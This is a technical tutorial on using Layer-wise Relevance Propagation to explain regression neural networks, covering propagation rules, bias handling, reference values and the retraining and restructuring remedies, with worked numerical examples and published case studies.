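# Applying Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to regression networks, and what the AlphaBeta rule and Guided Backpropagation do to the result

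## What LRP computes and what is different about a regression output

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It passes the network's output value backward, layer by layer, until each input has a share of it. If the network estimates house prices, each input, such as the floor area or the age of the building, gets an amount in euros, some positive and some negative. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a picture shows a cat.

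LRP needs only a real number at the output, so it also works for regression networks, which predict a quantity rather than a category. In regression, the zero point, sign and unit of that number have a meaning that they mostly lack in a classifier, and some of the LRP rules that became popular for images distort that meaning. Most of the extra care in regression goes into choosing rules that preserve signs and deciding what zero represents.

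### Dividing up a prediction

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A regression network typically ends in one neuron without a ReLU, so that the prediction can take any value, including a negative one.

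LRP is an attribution method. It takes a model f and one input x, and scores each input feature by how much of f(x) to credit to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the model as any function from the inputs to a real number, which covers both classifiers and regressors. They add that every attribution method compares the prediction with a reference point, whether or not the user chose one. In plain LRP, the reference is zero.

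A linear model's output is easy to divide among its features. If the price is 2,000 euros per square metre times the floor area, plus similar terms for the other features, then floor area contributes 200,000 euros to the price of a 100-square-metre house. Each feature's score is its weight times its value, w_i x_i. Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, measures only how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a feature, so it would give the 2,000, or a quantity derived from it, for every house. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) says that sensitivity analysis explains a local variation of the function, while a decomposition explains what made the function reach its value rather than zero.

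### The general rule

A deep network has no single weight per input, so LRP does the linear division one layer at a time. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron j in some layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to neuron k in the layer above. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of j to k. The relevance $R_k$ is the share of the output value that LRP assigns to neuron k. The backward pass begins with a starting relevance on the output neuron, usually the prediction itself, and then applies

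$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k$$

to each layer in turn. The fraction is j's part of everything that flowed into k on the forward pass. Neuron j collects that part of $R_k$ from every neuron k above it, and the total is its own relevance.

For each k the fractions add up to one, so the relevance that leaves k equals the relevance that arrives. The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the input scores add up to the starting relevance. This property is called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares it to electric current, which is conserved at each node of a circuit and therefore in the whole circuit.

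A rule can conserve relevance and still give a misleading explanation. Bach and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad rule for a linear classifier, which shares the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The scores add up correctly, but they all have the sign of the prediction, so when the output is positive, a feature that lowered it appears to have raised it. The result therefore depends on how the contribution $z_{jk}$ in the formula above is defined, and different definitions give different LRP rules. LRP-0 uses the signed product $a_j w_{jk}$, while the AlphaBeta rule separates positive from negative contributions before sharing out the relevance.

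### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

- h1 = max(0, 3x1 − 2x2)
- h2 = max(0, −x1 + 4x2)
- y = 3h1 − 4h2

For input A = (2, 1), the first hidden neuron receives 6 − 2 = 4 and the second receives −2 + 4 = 2. Both sums are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the prediction is y = 12 − 8 = 4.

LRP-0 runs backward from a starting relevance of 4. The contributions to the output are 12 from h1 and −8 from h2, which sum to 4, so h1 gets (12/4) × 4 = 12 and h2 gets (−8/4) × 4 = −8. In the layer below, h1 received contributions of 6 from x1 and −2 from x2, which sum to 4. Its relevance of 12 splits into (6/4) × 12 = 18 for x1 and (−2/4) × 12 = −6 for x2. h2 received −2 from x1 and 4 from x2, which sum to 2. Its relevance of −8 splits into (−2/2) × (−8) = 8 for x1 and (4/2) × (−8) = −16 for x2. So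 x1 scores 18 + 8 = 26 and x2 scores −6 − 16 = −22, and these sum to the starting relevance of 4.

The score of 8 that x1 gets through h2 is positive because x1 reduces h2 and h2 reduces the output, so x1 raises the output by this route. In general, as Bach and colleagues describe, relevance changes sign whenever a contribution has the opposite sign to the net sum at the neuron above. LRP-0 therefore accounts for double negatives, which a rule that ignores negative contributions cannot do.

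The same steps for two more inputs, B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 2), give the following.

| Input | h1, h2 | Prediction y | Relevance of h1, h2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 4, 2 | 4 | 12, −8 | 26 | −22 | 4 |
| B = (1, 1) | 1, 3 | −9 | 3, −12 | 13 | −22 | −9 |
| C = (1, 2) | 0, 7 | −28 | 0, −28 | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The predictions at B and C are negative, but a positive score still means that the input raised the prediction, and a negative score that the input lowered it. At C, the first hidden neuron receives 3 − 4 = −1, so its ReLU outputs zero and the neuron passes no relevance to the inputs.

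### Where relevance leaks: biases and the stabiliser

In a network with biases, each bias also contributes to the sum at its neuron. LRP usually treats the bias as an extra neuron in the layer below, with activation 1, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) does the same in its general rule. This extra neuron receives a share of the relevance like any other, but that share never reaches the inputs. For a neuron with bias $b_k$ and total sum $z_k$, Bach and colleagues give the remaining relevance as $R_k (1 - b_k / z_k)$.

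In a regression network, the bias can account for most of the prediction. Suppose the example network predicts 4 °C for input A, and someone converts the output to kelvin by adding a bias of 273.15. The prediction becomes 277.15. If the bias is counted as an extra neuron, it receives a score of 273.15 and the inputs keep their scores of 26 and −22, which add up to 4 rather than to the new prediction. That seems right, since the inputs haven't changed.

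Some implementations leave the bias out of the denominator to force exact conservation. The whole 277.15 then goes to the inputs, and the scores grow by a factor of about 69, to roughly 1,801 and −1,524. Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing the bias's share to the neurons in the layer below. Splitting it equally gives about 94 for x1 and 183 for x2, so the second input now seems to have raised the prediction. All three treatments are defensible readings of "LRP", and the last two satisfy conservation exactly. Anyone who reports LRP scores for a regression network should say how they treated the biases.

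The other leak is intentional. When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the fractions become huge. LRP-epsilon adds a small stabiliser ε to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}\right)} R_k$$

The stabiliser ε absorbs a little relevance at every neuron, and more where the net sum is closer to zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, because of biases and ε, relevance is only approximately conserved in practice.

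The size of the approximation error depends on ε, and the sum of the scores is a poor guide to it. For example, ε = 1 is far too large for such a small network, but it illustrates the problem. Input A then gets scores of about 15.8 and −12.4 instead of 26 and −22. Each score has shrunk by around 40 percent, but their sum has fallen only from 4 to 3.4 because the positive and negative changes largely offset each other.

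The formula in Bach and colleagues adds ε to the denominator when the sum is positive and subtracts it when the sum is negative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) prints the rule with a plain +ε. The two versions are equivalent for active ReLU neurons, whose sums are always positive, but the output neuron of a regression network has no ReLU, so its sum can be negative. If it predicts −0.05 and ε is 0.1, a plain +ε makes the denominator positive and reverses the sign of every score in the explanation.

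A prediction of exactly zero causes a different problem. The input (2.2, 1.3) gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 3, so two strong effects cancel and y = 12 − 12 = 0. LRP-0 then has to divide zero by zero, and LRP-epsilon assigns zero relevance to both inputs. That might be acceptable for a classifier, where zero means "undecided", but zero is an ordinary forecast for a regression network that predicts, for example, how far a temperature will be from its seasonal average.

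### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input is a shorter way to compute the LRP-0 scores in the table. This attribution method multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. When both hidden neurons are on, the example network reduces to y = 3(3x1 − 2x2) − 4(−x1 + 4x2) = 13x1 − 22x2, so the derivatives are 13 and −22. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (26, −22) at A and (13, −22) at B. At C only h2 is on, so y = 4x1 − 16x2 and the scores are (4, −32).

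The agreement holds for every ReLU network without biases. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. At the output this is true with c = 1, since the starting relevance is the prediction. Put it into the LRP-0 rule, with $z_k$ for the sum at neuron k:

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \, \frac{a_k}{z_k} \, c_k$$

For a ReLU neuron, $a_k / z_k$ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, which matches the ReLU's derivative. So $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} (a_k / z_k) c_k$ is the chain rule, and $c_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$. At the bottom layer, the relevance of an input is therefore its value times the derivative of the output with respect to that input.

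These scores add up to the prediction because doubling all the inputs to a network of this kind doubles its output. Montavon and colleagues state the property as f(tx) = t f(x) for t ≥ 0, and differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives the sum. If the network has biases, this property no longer holds and the scores no longer add up to the prediction. They still equal Gradient × Input as long as the denominator includes the biases, because $a_k / z_k$ is still 1 or 0. This is probably why Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for networks without biases, whereas Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, require only that all the nonlinearities be ReLUs.

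Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for any activation function f, LRP-epsilon is the input times a modified gradient in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative of f (they treat ε as negligible). For the hyperbolic tangent, which passes through the origin, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z and stays bounded. Because the sigmoid and softplus functions do not pass through the origin, their ratio can become very large near z = 0, and in their image experiments LRP-epsilon then concentrated its scores on a few features. Regression networks often end in softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, when their predictions must be positive, as with rainfall totals. If the sum at that last neuron is 0.01, softplus outputs about 0.70, and a backward pass through softplus multiplies every score by about 70.

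With a noticeable ε, LRP-epsilon matches Gradient × Input closely but not exactly. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. The signed scores from the two methods correlated at 0.95. The researchers set ε to 0.1, which they call relatively large, and that presumably explains some of the gap.

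The equivalence means that LRP-0 takes little compute and is easy to check, but it also exposes two limits. An input whose value is zero always gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. What zero means also depends on how the data were prepared. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz system never visits the all-zero state in its raw coordinates, whereas after standardisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread) zero is the average state, and a variable near its average rightly gets little credit.

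The other limit is that the scores describe the network only with its current set of active neurons. A score of 26 for x1 at input A does not mean that the prediction would drop by 26 without x1. Setting x1 to zero switches off the first hidden neuron, and the prediction drops by 20, to −16. Setting x2 to zero raises the prediction by 14, not by 22.

### What a classifier supplies and a regressor lacks

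The arithmetic so far is the same for any kind of output, but the relevance scores mean different things in regression and classification. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses LRP to trace what a trained forecasting model relies on, applies the same single backward pass to the predicted mean in regression and to a class score in classification.

Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier with a decision threshold at zero, so that a positive output means the object is predicted to be present and a negative output means it is predicted to be absent. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 to move the threshold to zero. Zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, so explaining why the output is not zero explains the decision. The output also refers to a class, such as "cat", so a positive relevance score is evidence for that class and a negative one is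 evidence against it.

A predicted temperature of 4 °C has no such threshold. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, and no weather station will record zero kelvin. There is also no class to find evidence for. At input B, where the prediction is −9, x2 has a score of −22, and it would be odd to call that evidence against the prediction, since x2 is the reason the prediction is so low. Letzgus and colleagues add that a classifier's output also gives a rough measure of its confidence, which a predicted quantity does not. They advise against applying explanation methods from classification unchanged to regression, mainly because of the fixed zero, and they propose that the user choose a more useful reference value. Their advice is sound as a warning about interpretation, but plain LRP is still valid on a regression network. The scores in the table above correctly explain why y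 is 4 and not 0, and the only doubt is whether the user wanted that comparison.

Unlike a classification score, a regression output has a unit. Each fraction in the propagation rule is a pure number, so if the output is in euros, the relevance of each input is also in euros. Letzgus and colleagues regard this as the main opportunity in regression, because an amount of money or energy attributed to one part of a system has direct uses, such as pricing. They observe that explanations of classifiers are mostly presented as heatmaps or lists of the top features, and the benchmarks tend to check only which features rank highest or in what order. A rule can do well on such benchmarks and still get every magnitude wrong, so good results on images are weak evidence that it suits a regression network. Higgs and colleagues, writing about weather and climate models, also treat the size and direction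 of an effect as worth interpreting in their own right, and they list the loss of sign information among the faults that can distort both.

Conservation matters more when the scores have a unit, since amounts in euros that do not add up to the price are hard to use. However, Letzgus and colleagues warn that one can rescale the output of any explanation method to sum to the prediction, and that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect real contributions. In the example network, the bare derivatives at input A are 13 and −22, which sum to −9. Multiplying both by −4/9 makes them sum to the required 4 and gives scores of about −5.8 for x1 and 9.8 for x2. Both scores have the opposite sign to their LRP-0 counterparts.

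## Choosing the output, its sign and its reference value

Before running the backward pass, the user must choose the number that it will divide among the inputs. In a network with one output, this is usually the prediction, but it can also be the difference between the prediction and a reference value. For example, a predicted temperature of 15.4 °C is 1.3 degrees above the nineteenth-century average and 2.6 degrees below a projection for the end of this century. Each choice gives the inputs different scores, and often changes which inputs score highest.

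### Which number to explain

LRP starts from a single real number, but many regression networks have several outputs. A weather model, for example, may predict the temperature at thousands of grid points. Higgs and colleagues allow the starting number to be any one output or any differentiable combination of outputs, such as a sum or the mean over a region. Meteorologists chose such numbers long before neural networks, when they calculated how sensitive a forecast was to its starting conditions. Higgs and colleagues give the example of Kleist and Morgan, who used several of them, including the forecast error and the vertical motion of the air, to study a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast.

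Explaining a sum or a mean of outputs only requires adding one linear neuron on top of them, with weights of 1 for a sum or 1/n for a mean. Every LRP rule multiplies a neuron's relevance by fractions that depend only on the forward pass, so the scores for a sum are the sums of the scores for each output. Suppose the example network had a second output, y′ = 2h2. At input A this output is 4, and LRP-0 gives −4 to x1 and 8 to x2. The scores for y were 26 and −22, so the scores for y + y′ are 22 and −14.

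The combined score of x2 doesn't show that x2 lowers one output and raises the other. Similarly, the mean over a region can hide an input that warms one half of the region and cools the other. Explaining each output separately avoids this but requires one backward pass per output. Adding up the absolute values of the separate scores, as Higgs and colleagues did for their overview maps, measures overall importance but loses the sign. A sum also needs outputs in the same unit, because adding degrees to hectopascals leaves the scores without a usable unit.

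### What standardising does to zero

Standardising the inputs and targets changes what zero means for each. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) follows this common practice in its tabular experiments, where networks predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality.

A standardised target is zero at the training mean, so about half of all predictions are negative if the targets are spread roughly evenly around their mean. For house prices it is probably more than half, because a few expensive houses pull the mean above the typical price. LRP-0 works with a negative starting relevance, as inputs B and C showed, but alpha1beta0 then gives every input a negative or zero score.

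Letzgus and colleagues recommend converting the trained network's output back to the original unit before explaining it. Suppose the mean price is 300,000 euros, the standard deviation is 100,000 euros, and the network outputs 0.4, which means 340,000 euros. The conversion multiplies the last layer's weights by 100,000 and adds 300,000 to its bias. As in the kelvin example, the result then depends on how the software treats the bias. If there are no other biases, the inputs share either the 40,000 euros above the mean or the whole 340,000.

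Standardising the inputs has a separate effect, which is easiest to see in the linear price model from earlier. Its 200,000 euros for the floor area were relative to a house of no size at all. Compared with an average house of 80 square metres, the same floor area contributes only 40,000. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, write the general score as

$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

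where $\hat{x}$ is the reference input. The familiar $w_i x_i$ is the special case in which the reference input is zero. Standardising the inputs replaces that zero with the average input.

The example network shows the same effect. If we measure both inputs from B = (1, 1) instead of from zero, so that u1 = x1 − 1 and u2 = x2 − 1, the hidden neurons become max(0, 3u1 − 2u2 + 1) and max(0, −u1 + 4u2 + 3), and input A becomes (1, 0). The network's predictions stay the same. But with biases counted as extra neurons, LRP-0 now gives 13 to x1, 0 to x2 and −9 to the biases, whereas before it gave 26 to x1 and −22 to x2. The 13 is the difference between the predictions at A (4) and B (−9). x2 receives no relevance for that difference because it has the same value at both points.

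The zero point of the inputs need not correspond to the zero point of the output. In a nonlinear network, the prediction for the average input generally differs from the average prediction. For example, the average of inputs A and C is (1.5, 1.5), for which the network predicts −13.5, but its average prediction for A and C is −12. Higgs and colleagues add that the average input may be a state that never occurs.

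Higgs and colleagues describe each LRP rule as having its own reference for every neuron, a set of incoming values at which the neuron's output would be zero. LRP-0 reaches this reference by shrinking all the incoming values towards zero. Alpha1beta0 shrinks only those with positive contributions and leaves the others unchanged, so the negative contributions never enter the explanation. Two people using the same network and standardised data can therefore explain a prediction relative to different references if they choose different rules.

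### One temperature explained against four references

Mamalakis and colleagues measured how much the reference matters in a climate task. They trained a small ReLU network to estimate the global mean temperature that results from outside influences such as greenhouse gases, ignoring natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The inputs were simulated maps of yearly temperature from 1850 to 2100, each with 10,512 grid points. The network's average error on new simulations was about 0.07 °C. It predicted 15.4 °C for one simulated map for 2022, and the researchers explained this prediction against four reference maps.

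| Reference map | Prediction for it | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | A broad band between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
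| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal for the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century, but they do not stand out against a reference of zero. Many parts of the deep tropics stand out against zero but matter little for that difference. The zero reference mostly shows that the tropics are warm, which climate scientists already know. The comparison with 2025 was more informative because the simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the Pacific, and the explanation gave it little weight. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations.

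These maps come from two methods that let the user choose the reference input. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between each input feature and its reference value by the average gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. Deep SHAP approximates each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. The two methods gave almost identical maps when they shared a reference. LRP and Gradient × Input use a zero reference unless modified, so Mamalakis and colleagues warn that people comparing methods can mistake a difference in references for a difference in quality.

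A reference input is more specific than a reference value, because many inputs can lead to the same output. In the example network, B = (1, 1) and (2, 1.59) both give −9. The prediction at A is 13 higher than at either input, but the difference from B is due to x1 alone and the difference from (2, 1.59) is due to x2 alone. The question "Why 4 and not −9?" therefore has no unique answer without a further constraint. The methods that Letzgus and colleagues propose for LRP take only a reference value from the user and use the network's hidden neurons or further training to determine the rest.

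### The early objection, and the detour through classes

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) introduced LRP to the earth sciences in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*. They found the formulations from the original LRP paper "not well suited" to regression, because in regression one wants to know which inputs raise the output and which lower it. They suggested developing a version specifically for regression, but noted that researchers in other fields had already used LRP on regression networks.

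The objection is correct for the rule they used, which passes relevance back only through positive weights and positive biases. For the step from the first hidden layer to standardised inputs, they used another rule, which shares relevance in proportion to squared weights, regardless of the input's value or sign. But Bach and colleagues had also published signed rules, and LRP-0 separates the inputs that raise a prediction from those that lower it. The objection is therefore better read as one against positive-only rules than against LRP in general.

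Positive-only rules aside, a zero reference can be quite suitable when the output is never negative and zero has a natural meaning. Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, studied a network that estimates the hyperbolic volume of a knot, a positive number that describes the space around it. The network's input is the knot's Jones polynomial, an algebraic expression that mathematicians use to tell knots apart. LRP helped the researchers to work out which features of the polynomial the network relied on, and from this they derived a formula that needs only one evaluation of it:

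$$V \approx 6.20 \, \log\left(|J(e^{3\pi i/4})| + 6.77\right) - 0.94$$

The formula's average error is 2.86 percent over the first 1.7 million knots, similar to the network's own error. This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap because the formula can be tested without the network, but it provides little evidence about outputs that can be negative.

Toms and colleagues proposed getting around the problem by dividing the continuous output into classes. In one of their examples, the network predicts months ahead only whether temperatures on the west coast of North America will be above or below normal. The decision boundary then serves as the reference value, and the usual methods for classifiers apply.

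Letzgus and colleagues object that converting a regression output into classes discards its unit and leaves the size of the scores undetermined. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a predicted price P is above 1,000. The functions P, tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 and P²/1000 all cross 1,000 at the same point, so they give the same decisions. At P = 1,100, they exceed 1,000 by 100, 1 and 210 respectively. An explanation of the decision could divide up any of these amounts, but only the first is the price difference. Classes are a reasonable choice only when the user cares about the threshold and not the amounts, as with a flood warning.

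### Explaining the difference from a reference value

Letzgus and colleagues instead propose explaining the function

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the reference value. If a house normally sells for 1,000 and the network now predicts 1,200, the scores should add up to 200. Their example for the difficulties that follow is an auction with two bidders, in which the item sells at the higher bid. Let the high bid be x1 = 1,100 and the low bid x2 = 900. A network with three hidden ReLU neurons computes the maximum of two positive bids exactly:

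- a "sum" neuron, max(0, x1 + x2), with activation 2,000
- a "difference" neuron, max(0, x1 − x2), with activation 200
- a "reverse difference" neuron, max(0, x2 − x1), with activation 0

Each has an output weight of ½, so the prediction is 1,000 + 100 + 0 = 1,100.

With a reference of zero, LRP-0 in the top layer gives 1,000 to the sum neuron and 100 to the difference neuron. For the lower layer, suppose the rule shares relevance only over positive contributions. The sum neuron's 1,000 splits in the ratio 1,100 to 900, which is 550 and 450, and the difference neuron's 100 goes entirely to the high bidder. The scores are 650 for the high bidder and 450 for the low bidder. These are also the exact Shapley values if an absent bidder counts as a bid of zero. (LRP-0 in both layers would give 1,100 and 0, because at this point the output is simply x1.)

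Now suppose the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000 and wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100. The low bidder was not willing to pay even 1,000, so intuitively the high bidder is responsible for the whole 100.

The obvious way to build g is to subtract 1,000 from the output bias. If the bias counts as an extra neuron, it receives −1,000, the hidden neurons receive what they did before, and the bidders still get 650 and 450. Letzgus and colleagues note more generally that the explanation stays essentially the same except for one more unexplained term. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, the hidden neurons share the remaining 100 in the old proportions, and the bidders get 59.1 and 40.9, which is the original explanation multiplied by 100/1,100. The low bidder still gets about two fifths of the credit, although the price would have been the same without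 that bid.

But the hidden neurons still represent the price as a large common amount plus a small difference. Explaining the last 100 differently requires an internal representation in which that 100 is visible. Letzgus and colleagues give two ways to get one.

### Retraining on a band of outputs

Retraining produces a second network, ĝ, which learns to output the difference from the reference directly. Its parameters θ minimise the squared error over training examples whose values lie in a chosen band:

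$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\hat{g}(x_n; \theta) - g(x_n)\right)^2 \cdot 1_{\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}}$$

The last factor is 1 inside the band from τ⁻ to τ⁺ and 0 outside it, which concentrates the training on predictions near the reference. The new network still predicts a difference in euros or degrees, so its explanations keep that unit, unlike a classifier's.

Without constraints, training could change only the output bias, by subtracting the reference value from it. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise freezing that bias at its original value, so that the layers below have to change. They also suggest freezing the early layers, which extract general features, or freezing all the weights and adjusting only the biases in the lower layers. Training should continue until the new network is as accurate as the old one.

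The main risk is that the new network makes similar predictions for different reasons. If the training data is too narrow, the network may pick up an accidental cue that the original never used, or lose one that the original used. If it loses one, the explanation would hide the fault the user was looking for. Retraining also requires the training data, which may be private, and a separate run for each reference value.

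### Restructuring the last two layers

Restructuring changes the top of the network without training, and the resulting network computes g exactly. Restructuring requires a last hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a linear output layer.

The top layer computes $y = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$. Instead of subtracting the reference from the output, the method subtracts a reference activation $\tilde{a}_j$ from each hidden neuron:

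$$y - \tilde{y} = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j) w_j + b, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j w_j = \tilde{y}$$

Many sets of reference activations satisfy this condition. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by a procedure they call flooding. They lower every activation by the same amount t, stop at zero where an activation is smaller than t, and adjust t until the condition holds:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \max(0, a_j - t)$$

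For positive t, the smaller of $a_j$ and t remains to be explained at each neuron. Large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, therefore go mostly into the reference, while small ones stay in the explanation.

In the auction, a reference of 1,000 requires ½(2,000 − t) + ½(200 − t) = 1,000, so t = 100. The reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. After subtracting these, the sum neuron and the difference neuron each have an activation of 100, so each receives a relevance of 50, compared with 1,000 and 100 respectively in the original network.

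After this step, each hidden neuron computes a ReLU minus a constant, which the usual LRP rules do not cover. With ρ for the ReLU and $z_j$ for the neuron's incoming sum, the following identity turns it back into ordinary ReLUs:

$$\rho(z_j) - \tilde{a}_j = \rho(z_j - \tilde{a}_j) + \rho(-z_j) - \rho(-z_j + \tilde{a}_j)$$

The program replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with three copies, which triples the layer's width. It multiplies the copies' incoming weights by 1, −1 and −1, sets the constants in their biases to $-\tilde{a}_j$, 0 and $\tilde{a}_j$, and multiplies their outgoing weights by 1, 1 and −1.

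For the sum neuron, only the copy ρ(2,000 − 1,900) = 100 is active. If we ignore its bias and share its relevance of 50 over the positive contributions, the high bidder gets 27.5 and the low bidder gets 22.5. For the difference neuron, only ρ(200 − 100) = 100 is active, and its relevance of 50 goes to the high bidder. The reverse difference neuron has two active copies, which cancel because both have an activation of 200 and their output weights are opposite.

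| Method | High bidder | Low bidder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Reference 1,000, plain rescaling | 59.1 | 40.9 | 100 |
| Reference 1,000, restructuring | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |

Restructuring moves the scores closer to the intuitive answer of 100 and 0, but they do not reach it because the sum neuron still accounts for half of the explanation and the low bidder gets a share of that half.

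A reference value above the prediction needs more care with the rule below. If the base price is 1,200, flooding gives a negative t, and the sum neuron's part of the shortfall passes through a copy in which both bids have negative contributions. A rule that distributes relevance only over positive contributions finds none in that copy, so a third of the −100 is lost, which does not happen with LRP-0.

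Flooding can also have more than one solution when the output weights have different signs. In the example network at input A, the hidden activations are 4 and 2, the output weights are 3 and −4, and the prediction is 4. For a reference of 2, both t = 10/3 and t = −2 satisfy the condition. Applying LRP-0 below the output layer and ignoring biases gives x1 and x2 scores of 23 and −21 for t = 10/3, and −17 and 19 for t = −2. Both pairs sum to 2, but only the positive t fits the stated purpose of flooding, which is to move large activations into the reference, so an implementation should ensure it finds that solution.

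The reference activations depend on the weights of one output neuron, so a network with many outputs must be restructured separately for each one. Networks that end in something other than a ReLU layer and a linear layer need retraining instead.

### How much the two remedies improve the scores

Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs each. Three were synthetic: the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function, and the standard nonlinear Friedman test function. The other two covered the progress of diabetes in 442 patients and the prices of 506 homes in Boston. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and a linear output. The researchers used LRP-gamma with γ = 2.5 in the lower layer and LRP-0 (γ = 0) in the upper one.

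Shapley values served as the standard because they are feasible to calculate with so few inputs. The error measure was the mean squared difference from the Shapley values, divided by the error of random scores with the correct sum, so a value of 1 is no better than chance. This measure reflects the size of each score as well as the ranking. The table shows the errors for a reference halfway between the prediction for an all-zero input and the highest prediction.

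| Dataset | Plain rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all datasets and reference values, restructuring had an error more than 22 percent lower than rescaling, and retraining had an error 17 percent lower. A cruder correction, which subtracts an equal part of the reference value from every score, was often far worse than chance. In the auction, it would give the bidders 150 and −50. Restructuring had an even larger advantage over rescaling in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that a wide layer can spread one large effect over many neurons with small activations, which flooding then treats as many small effects.

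The improvement is consistent, but rescaling already removes most of the error of a random explanation, and the better methods still leave between an eighth and a third of it. The standard is also questionable. A Shapley value needs a reference input at which the function is zero, and g is generally not zero at the original reference input. Letzgus and colleagues solved this by replacing g with max(0, g). In the auction, this clipping gives Shapley values of 100 and 0, instead of 650 and 450 with −1,000 left unexplained. It seems sensible here, but it largely determines what counts as correct. It also works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction, so the tests left out every prediction below its reference value, which would be about half of them with standardised targets and the mean as the reference.

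### Ages and molecules

In a larger test, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network on about 20,000 photographs of faces to predict the person's age. They restructured its last layers for references of 10, 40 and 80 years and compared the results for three faces, of people aged 1, 50 and 96. For the 96-year-old, nearly every part of the face counted towards a higher age when the reference was 10. With a reference of 80, the scores concentrated around the eyes. For the baby, the eyes were also the main reason the network predicted an age below 10. When the reference was higher, the baby's hat mattered more and appeared to raise the predicted age, possibly because it resembled white hair.

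The 50-year-old had no strong scores in either direction when the reference was 40. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the network found nothing in this face that was unusual for the age group. The map is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because t is usually small when the prediction is close to the reference, and flooding leaves at most t of any activation to explain. Two strong features that cancelled each other out would therefore also disappear. The study relies on visual inspection of three faces, and it is better evidence that the reference changes the map than that each map is right.

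The molecular study used SchNet, a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms, and an extension of LRP for graph networks that assigned parts of this energy to atoms and bonds. With a reference of zero, most of the relevance went to the atoms, and the differences between bonds were hard to see. The researchers then retrained the network using the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds as the reference. The atoms now received much less relevance, and the double bonds and aromatic ring of paracetamol stood out from the single bonds. Over 100 molecules, bonds of higher order received more energy in both networks, as chemists would expect.

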